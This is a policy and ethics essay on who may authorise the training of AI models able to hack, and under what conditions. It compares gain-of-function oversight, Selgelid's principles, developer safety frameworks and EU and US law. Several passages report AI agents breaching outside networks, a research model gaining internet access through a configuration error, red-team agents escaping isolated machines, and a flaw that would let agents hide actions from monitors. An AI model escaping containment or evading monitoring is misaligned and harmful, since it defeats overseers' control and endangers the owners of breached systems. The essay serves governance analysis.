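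Saxe himself draws the opposite conclusion. He worries that companies in democracies will come to rely on models that China indirectly controls, and will let those models run commands on their servers. He wants American companies to publish stronger open-weight models, and accepts that this would make attackers more capable. Depending on a rival's software is a real danger, and it is a reason to have good American coding models. But it isn't a reason to train those models to hack, except to the extent that developers can't separate hacking ability from coding ability.

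The rivalry argument is stronger on non-consequentialist grounds than it first looks, because a government has special duties to its own citizens. It may put their safety ahead of foreigners' safety in a way that a company may not do for its customers. But these duties only permit a government to build missiles to protect its people, not to test them over a neighbour's towns. Likewise, America's duty to protect Americans did not excuse OpenAI when one of its agents entered a health portal belonging to Australians, who are citizens of an allied country.

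### Whether they could all hold back

If each developer trains because the others will, an agreement to slow down could leave all of them better off. Whether they could keep it depends on what each would gain by breaking it. Here are invented payoffs for one developer:

| | Rival holds back | Rival trains |
|---|---|---|
| Developer holds back | 4 | 0 |
| Developer trains | 3 | 1 |

With these payoffs, a developer does best by doing whatever its rival does. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 4*p* and training is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, so the developer should hold back if *p* is above one half. The two companies need confidence in each other, which inspectors could supply. But if training while the rival holds back is worth 5 instead of 3, training is worth 1 + 4*p*, which is always more than 4*p*. Then trust isn't enough, and someone has to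 penalize breaking the agreement.

Some of the industry's leaders sound as if they would hold back if they were confident that their rivals would too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026) reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed about pacing and promised to match Anthropic's commitment, while Musk wrote "Dario is right".

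The evaluators could give each company some of the confidence it needs in the others, but agreeing to be evaluated doesn't oblige anyone to slow down. By December, OpenAI had a successor to GPT-6 Astra that solved AISI's hardest range much faster. This broke no specific promise, because the exchange in September had settled little and Altman hadn't given a pace.

Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Meta's delay shows that a company can hold back a model without an industry agreement. But a company that delays alone falls behind its rivals, so it is likely to do so only for problems it can fix quickly.

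President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). On the same day, he and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, can't be enforced in court, and doesn't cover the pace of development. Without enforcement by the American government, the companies would have to punish violators themselves, and they have few ways to do so.

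Even an agreement among all the leading American companies would leave out the developers of the open-weight models that are catching up with theirs. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing certain closed models for cyber risk doesn't cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Saxe thinks stopping the spread of these abilities would take more cooperation between the United States and China than they have managed over Taiwan, Iran or climate change.

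Events since he wrote that in July give slight grounds for hope. In September the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). At the end of November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he would put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain takes over the G20 presidency next year, and that he hoped for a global agreement. But the Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) also quotes AISI as seeing no evidence that progress in hacking ability will slow. Diplomacy usually takes years, and even a few months' delay could mean negotiating over much more capable models.

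Saxe's objection is strongest against plans to stop the spread permanently. A pause among the leading American companies would achieve less, but it wouldn't need China's consent. If developers outside the pause are 4 to 7 months behind and would keep going at the same speed, the pause could delay the capability by about that long. If they have been learning from the leading companies, the delay could be longer. Either way, the American companies would have to agree before any of them trained the model, because a later agreement could only restrict who uses it.

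## Who may authorise the training, and under what conditions

Anthropic and OpenAI needed nobody's permission to train models that can hack. By contrast, if virologists want American government money for an experiment that could make a virus more dangerous, officials must review and approve the plan before the work begins. Since the summer of 2026, AI developers have proposed similar reviews for training.

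### Reviewing the experiment before it starts

In 2011, two research groups, one in Rotterdam and one in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. They wanted to know whether the virus could cause a human pandemic. By the time a US federal advisory board on biosecurity examined the work, both groups had finished and were preparing to publish. The board asked them to leave out the details, then changed its mind in 2012, and two journals printed the papers. Since the new viruses already existed, the board was in effect deciding who should have access to the details.

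The next intervention came earlier in the process, at the funding stage. In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. It lifted the pause in December 2017, when the health department began reviewing such projects before funding them. The department sent only a few projects through this review and didn't publish the reviewers' names.

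In 2024 the White House issued a policy covering more pathogens. The day before it was due to take effect in May 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave his science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy. The deadline passed without a revision or replacement, leaving the United States with no settled review procedure that autumn while the suspension continued.

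These rules work mainly through federal funding, so they give the government little power over AI companies that pay for their own training. Applying similar rules to those companies would probably require a licensing law.

### Selgelid's principles and a planned training run

During the funding pause, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) commissioned an ethical analysis from the bioethicist Michael Selgelid, who published it as *Gain-of-Function Research* (2016). He proposed eight principles, each of which an experiment can satisfy to a greater or lesser degree. The better an experiment does overall, the more acceptable it is.

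Suppose a developer plans to train a new coding model with reinforcement learning, partly on security tasks. The developer expects the model to hack better than GPT-6 Astra and intends to offer it to vetted defenders first.

*Research imperative* is about how important the work is. Finding flaws in hospital software is important, but Anthropic's existing models have already flagged tens of thousands of possible flaws that nobody has checked. The developer would have to explain what a stronger model adds. If the developer mostly wants a coding product that sells better, the training run does poorly on this criterion.

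*Proportionality* compares the expected benefits of the training with its risks. The result depends heavily on how fast people install security patches and how likely someone is to steal the model, and reasonable estimates of both could support either approving or refusing the training.

*Minimisation of risks* means choosing the least dangerous way to get the benefit. The developer could leave security tasks out of the training, or give defenders more help with an older model. If it has tried neither, the training run does badly on this principle, even when its benefits exceed its risks.

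*Manageability of risks* concerns whether the developer could control the remaining danger. A training run with no internet connection and constant monitoring would be much better controlled than the runs of July 2026, but the developer still could not recall a stolen model.

*Justice* is about who gets the benefits and who bears the risks. A clinic that can't install updates gains little from the model but is still exposed to its risks. The developer could make this fairer by paying for repairs and compensating anyone its agents harm.

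For Selgelid, *good governance* means that the decision should reflect the public's values, including how much risk people are willing to take. A training run approved only by the company's managers meets this standard poorly.

*Evidence* means basing the decision on good information. The developer would know a lot about what earlier models can do on test networks, but much less about how often real attackers would succeed.

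*International outlook and engagement* matters because viruses and hackers both cross borders. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach through a general inbox, weeks after discovering it. It would be better if, before the planned run, the developer agreed with foreign governments on whom to call about a breach.

On this assessment, the run does fairly well on manageability and poorly on justice and governance. Selgelid doesn't say how much each principle should count, so a developer that wants to go ahead could always emphasise the principles that support doing so. The principles are more useful for showing what the developer could change. The developer could improve the run on at least five of the eight before starting it, and most of the changes would cost far less than the training.

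### Where the comparison fails

Dangerous biology requires a laboratory, and Happe and colleagues point out that the expense of setting one up limits abuse, while an extra copy of an AI model costs almost nothing. A stolen model is also ready to run, without the work needed to keep a virus sample alive and grow it. These differences make the case for reviewing training stronger than the case for reviewing experiments, at least where theft is the worry. But the worst case for a pandemic virus is much worse, because the virus copies itself and can kill millions of people, who can't protect themselves by installing a patch as computer users can.

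A model also has far more uses than a ferret experiment, so rejecting a training run may deprive people in other fields, such as accountants and cancer researchers, of a better tool. Reviewers of AI training should therefore focus on changing plans, for example by having the developer remove certain tasks, and reject only plans that can't be fixed.

The third difference is that a virologist's plan names the virus and the intended change, whereas a model may acquire a dangerous ability partway through training. Biologists also get unexpected results, and the NIH has tried to plan for them. In 2016 it allowed the research group EcoHealth Alliance to combine parts of bat coronaviruses on condition that the group stop and report if a new virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. In 2021 the NIH said that EcoHealth had failed to report a worrying result promptly. EcoHealth replied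 that it had included the result in a progress report.

A training plan could contain a similar rule, such as requiring the developer to stop and notify a reviewer if any checkpoint takes over a particular practice network. Given the dispute over EcoHealth, somebody other than the developer should probably run that test.

### OpenAI's rules

Among developers' written policies, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) comes closest to regulating training. It sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI must protect a model that reaches High against theft while developing it and against misuse before releasing it. If a model reaches Critical, the framework also requires safeguards during development, "irrespective of deployment plans". If a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity, OpenAI promised to halt its further development until the company had specified what safeguards would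 be good enough.

This governs whether OpenAI may continue a training run. The company also promises "extreme caution" with models it forecasts will reach Critical, but nobody has to approve the start of training. A group of senior staff makes recommendations, management can accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

The rule also applies very late. OpenAI designed the thresholds around severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The breach of Hugging Face was far smaller. Astra, the first model OpenAI rated Critical, was not involved, so the company's strictest development rule didn't cover the models that carried out the breach.

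OpenAI's framework includes a version of the "others will build it" argument. If another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must announce the change, satisfy itself that overall risk won't rise meaningfully, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

The 2025 policy left the hardest part unfinished. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post from that year, objected that the company had not worked out how it would respond to Critical models. OpenAI said it expected to update the policy before any model reached that level. On 18 August 2026, it already suspected that Astra was Critical but still described the update as something it would do. It rated Astra Critical two weeks later, and no updated policy appears to have followed.

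Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt depends on how the promise is read, and no outsider had the authority to decide. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the framework committed the company to pausing development at the Critical level, and the company had never before paused any development over safety concerns. But OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) shows that on 7 August the company paused only the work on Astra that didn't meet a new set of security controls, which it announced in the same post. This is consistent with the promise if a list of controls drawn up that week counts as specifying the safeguards. On a stricter reading, the company should have stopped everything first and written the standards afterwards.

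The controls were substantial. OpenAI now aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they should stop the activity. In July, the agents took up to 13 hours to get from first access to administrative control of Hugging Face's servers, so a response within an hour would have been quick enough. The monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it watches.

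OpenAI had to stop training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training restarted on 1 October. During the pause, the company set teams of agents to break out of its training environment. Some escaped their isolated machines and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI then repaired. The company says it found no easy route that agents could have used without its monitors detecting them.

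Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. In a separate pilot review, METR and Redwood Research found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had since patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

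The training therefore continues under tighter rules. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company trains its leading models without live internet access and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. Training is part of the research stage, so the first review comes when a model is about to leave training.

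### Safety cases for training

OpenAI has also proposed a check that would come sooner. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given setting. Operators of dangerous technology have long had to write safety cases. A nuclear operator, for instance, might claim that its reactor will shut down safely in an earthquake, break this into smaller claims about the pumps and the control rods, and give test results for each one. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extended the idea from deploying AI models to developing them, which includes training.

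In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* took the same step, saying that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The guidelines cover three claims that a case for our planned run might make: that the agents can't reach the internet, that monitors would catch them if they did, and that training doesn't reward them for trying. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that OpenAI wants agents' records stored so that nobody can alter them, and wants developers to test their barriers with checkpoints from the run itself.

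The proposal would be an advance, but OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and admits that they can't yet be as rigorous as those in aviation. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a developer could finish pre-training, where a model picks up much of its knowledge of code, before it had to write anything. A safety case also has a narrower purpose than Selgelid's principles. It can show that a run is unlikely to hurt anyone, but the developer doesn't have to explain why the world needs the model.

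### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to go further than OpenAI's framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three early policies and found that all of them set conditions for halting development if safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in version 3.0 of its policy. It now relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This position is coherent for a company that believes the careful-developer argument, but it protects outsiders least when the race is closest, which is also when a developer is most tempted to hurry.

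Nine months later, Anthropic delayed training anyway. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that on 30 November the company postponed pre-training of its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. Unlike OpenAI's pauses, which interrupted work already under way, this one came before the run began. Anthropic had gone public eleven days earlier, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. The delay evidently didn't put investors off, though a single day's trading is little evidence of why they bought.

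Smaller research projects continue during the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), and Anthropic will decide for itself in January whether it has made enough progress. The company also plans to try waiting 14 days after training a model before using it to improve later ones. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

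Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is built around "critical capability levels". Google DeepMind (2025) says it applies safety and security measures before a model reaches those levels, as a normal part of development. In April 2026 it added a further set of levels to track. It formally reviews safety cases before public launches and, for models that could greatly speed up AI research, before large-scale internal use. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, reports that several internal councils can approve the response when a model sets off an alert.

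| Rule or practice | Starting a run | Continuing a run | Releasing the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | No approval needed | Extra safeguards at Critical | Safeguards from High upwards |
| OpenAI's proposed safety cases | Pre-training not covered | Documentation before reinforcement learning continues | Not covered |
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.0 | No approval needed | Pause only with a significant lead | Risk reports |
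| Anthropic's delay of November 2026 | Pre-training postponed to January | Smaller projects continue | Not covered |
| Google DeepMind's framework | No approval needed | Safety and security measures | Review of the safety case |

The developers wrote all of these rules themselves and can rewrite them, as Anthropic did.

### What the law requires before release

The European Union's AI Act mostly regulates products. Article 2(6) exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research. A commercial developer would struggle to fit that description, but it can use Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. This second exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase refers to planned trials, so an agent's accidental escape from a test probably wouldn't count as one.

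If a developer sells a powerful general-purpose model in Europe, the EU AI Act also covers the model's training. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass that threshold, so the notice may be due before training ends. The developer must also assess and reduce serious risks, including those that come from development, and protect the model against theft.

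These duties fall on companies that place a model on the market. A model that a company uses in-house can count as on the market if it is essential to a service for customers, but a model that never leaves the laboratory generally doesn't count. The Act therefore probably didn't cover the unreleased research model behind most of the Hugging Face breach.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, goes further in regulating unreleased models. It applies to anyone who has trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, and places heavier duties on companies that earn over $500 million a year. Those companies must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from internal use, and how they protect unreleased weights. They must also regularly send the state's emergency office summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal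 use.

But California's law requires disclosure rather than permission, so a company can start any training run it likes if it publishes a policy and follows it. The law also counts an incident as a catastrophe only if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Most of the incidents that developers must report involve injury, death or such a catastrophe, so they might not have to report a break-in that only exposed data.

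New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and largely follows California's approach. The legislature first passed a stricter bill, which would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm but still allowed them to train one.

OpenAI reads its legal duties in much the same way. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the California and EU rules, applies to the company's released models and, in some cases, to internal ones that might get around human oversight. OpenAI (2026) said when it announced the framework in May that some of its internal practices went beyond what the law required.

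Amodei wants Congress to close this gap, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) sets out his five principles for legislation, starting with risk assessment. InfoCom explains that developers would have to assess internal training and use as well as release, and that the state could block the training of models whose abilities had outgrown their safeguards. Companies would remain liable for harm they cause even if they had followed the rules. Otherwise, a developer could use official approval as a defence against claims from anyone its agents injured. American lawmakers were also working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill in August, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026).

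### Whether a company may decide alone

Even if a company understands its model better than any official does, that expertise is a reason to consult the company about training, not to let it make the decision, just as the engineer who knows most about a dam doesn't for that reason get to decide whether to flood the valley. The company could also say that training is its own business because it owns the computers, and that car makers don't ask permission before designing a car. But car makers have to meet safety standards that they didn't write.

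Amodei argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it. He opposes halting development, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. That may well be sincere, but it leaves everyone else depending on what one company believes, and a company whose business is AI has strong reasons to stay optimistic.

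OpenAI's leaders wrote in late November that society should decide how far artificial intelligence may exceed human intelligence, but they did not say who would enforce the limits or what governments would do. If that decision belongs to society, it is hard to see why a company should decide alone whether to train a model that can break into other people's networks, since those people face the risk now.

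Asking everyone with a computer to vote on each run is impossible, so someone has to act for them, and an independent reviewer could do part of this. Suppose a run would do more harm than good, and the developer has a 20% chance of wrongly approving it. If a reviewer with the same but independent chance of error must also agree, the chance that the run goes ahead falls to 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. However, requiring both to agree also blocks more good runs. If each independently rejects a good run 20% of the time, together they stop 1 − 0.8², or 36%, of good runs, compared with 20% for the developer alone. The extra review is therefore most useful where a bad run would do much more damage than the loss of a good one.

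Reviewers are hard to make independent of the developer. A reviewer who sees only what the developer provides, as METR and Redwood mostly did after the July breach, will tend to share the developer's mistakes. Embedded evaluators with the same access as employees, which Anthropic now has, should do better, though they have no power to stop a reckless run, only to report it.

A public authority could be given the power to authorise training. It could bind every developer in the country, so a careful company would not fall behind the others by waiting. Voters can also replace its officials, at least indirectly. But officials may be slow. METR estimated in the autumn that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so if a review took several months, officials could approve a plan that the developer had already abandoned.

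A regulator's approval also doesn't make a training run right. Trump has argued for lighter rules because China might catch up, and a regulator who shared that view might approve almost anything. An American regulator answers to Americans, but Australians can bear the consequences, as the Medicare breach showed. A licensed developer would therefore still owe them a justification.

### The danger of putting a government in charge

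The most serious objection to public control is that governments want to hack people too. For years, the US National Security Agency (NSA), despite its duty to protect Americans, chose on its own to keep secret a flaw in Microsoft Windows and an exploit for it, later known as EternalBlue, because it was useful for spying. After someone obtained the exploit, the NSA warned Microsoft, which issued a patch in March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit in April. In May, attackers whom the American and British governments linked to North Korea used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted patients' care at about a third of hospital trusts in England.

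A government that licenses the training of hacking models would face the same temptation on a larger scale. It could approve a run on condition that its intelligence agencies received a copy of the model, or discourage the developer from reporting flaws that those agencies wanted to use. OpenAI observes that states have a growing interest in building the most powerful systems, and connects this interest with national security. The EU's AI Act offers little protection here, since it exempts models intended exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

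This is a strong argument against letting a government own or direct such models, but a weaker one against letting it refuse a training run, because an authority that can only refuse doesn't need a copy of the model. Lawmakers could forbid the authority to share the developer's plans with intelligence agencies, require it to publish its reasons, and let the courts review them. They could also require it to ensure that developers report the flaws they find to whoever can fix them.

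Judging a hacking model could never be completely separated from using one. Somebody has to test the model before an authority can judge it, and the tests are most informative with the safeguards off. The people with the skill to judge such a model often work close to those who would like to use it. Britain's NCSC, for example, which warned companies about Astra-level attacks, is part of GCHQ, the intelligence agency that also breaks into foreign networks.
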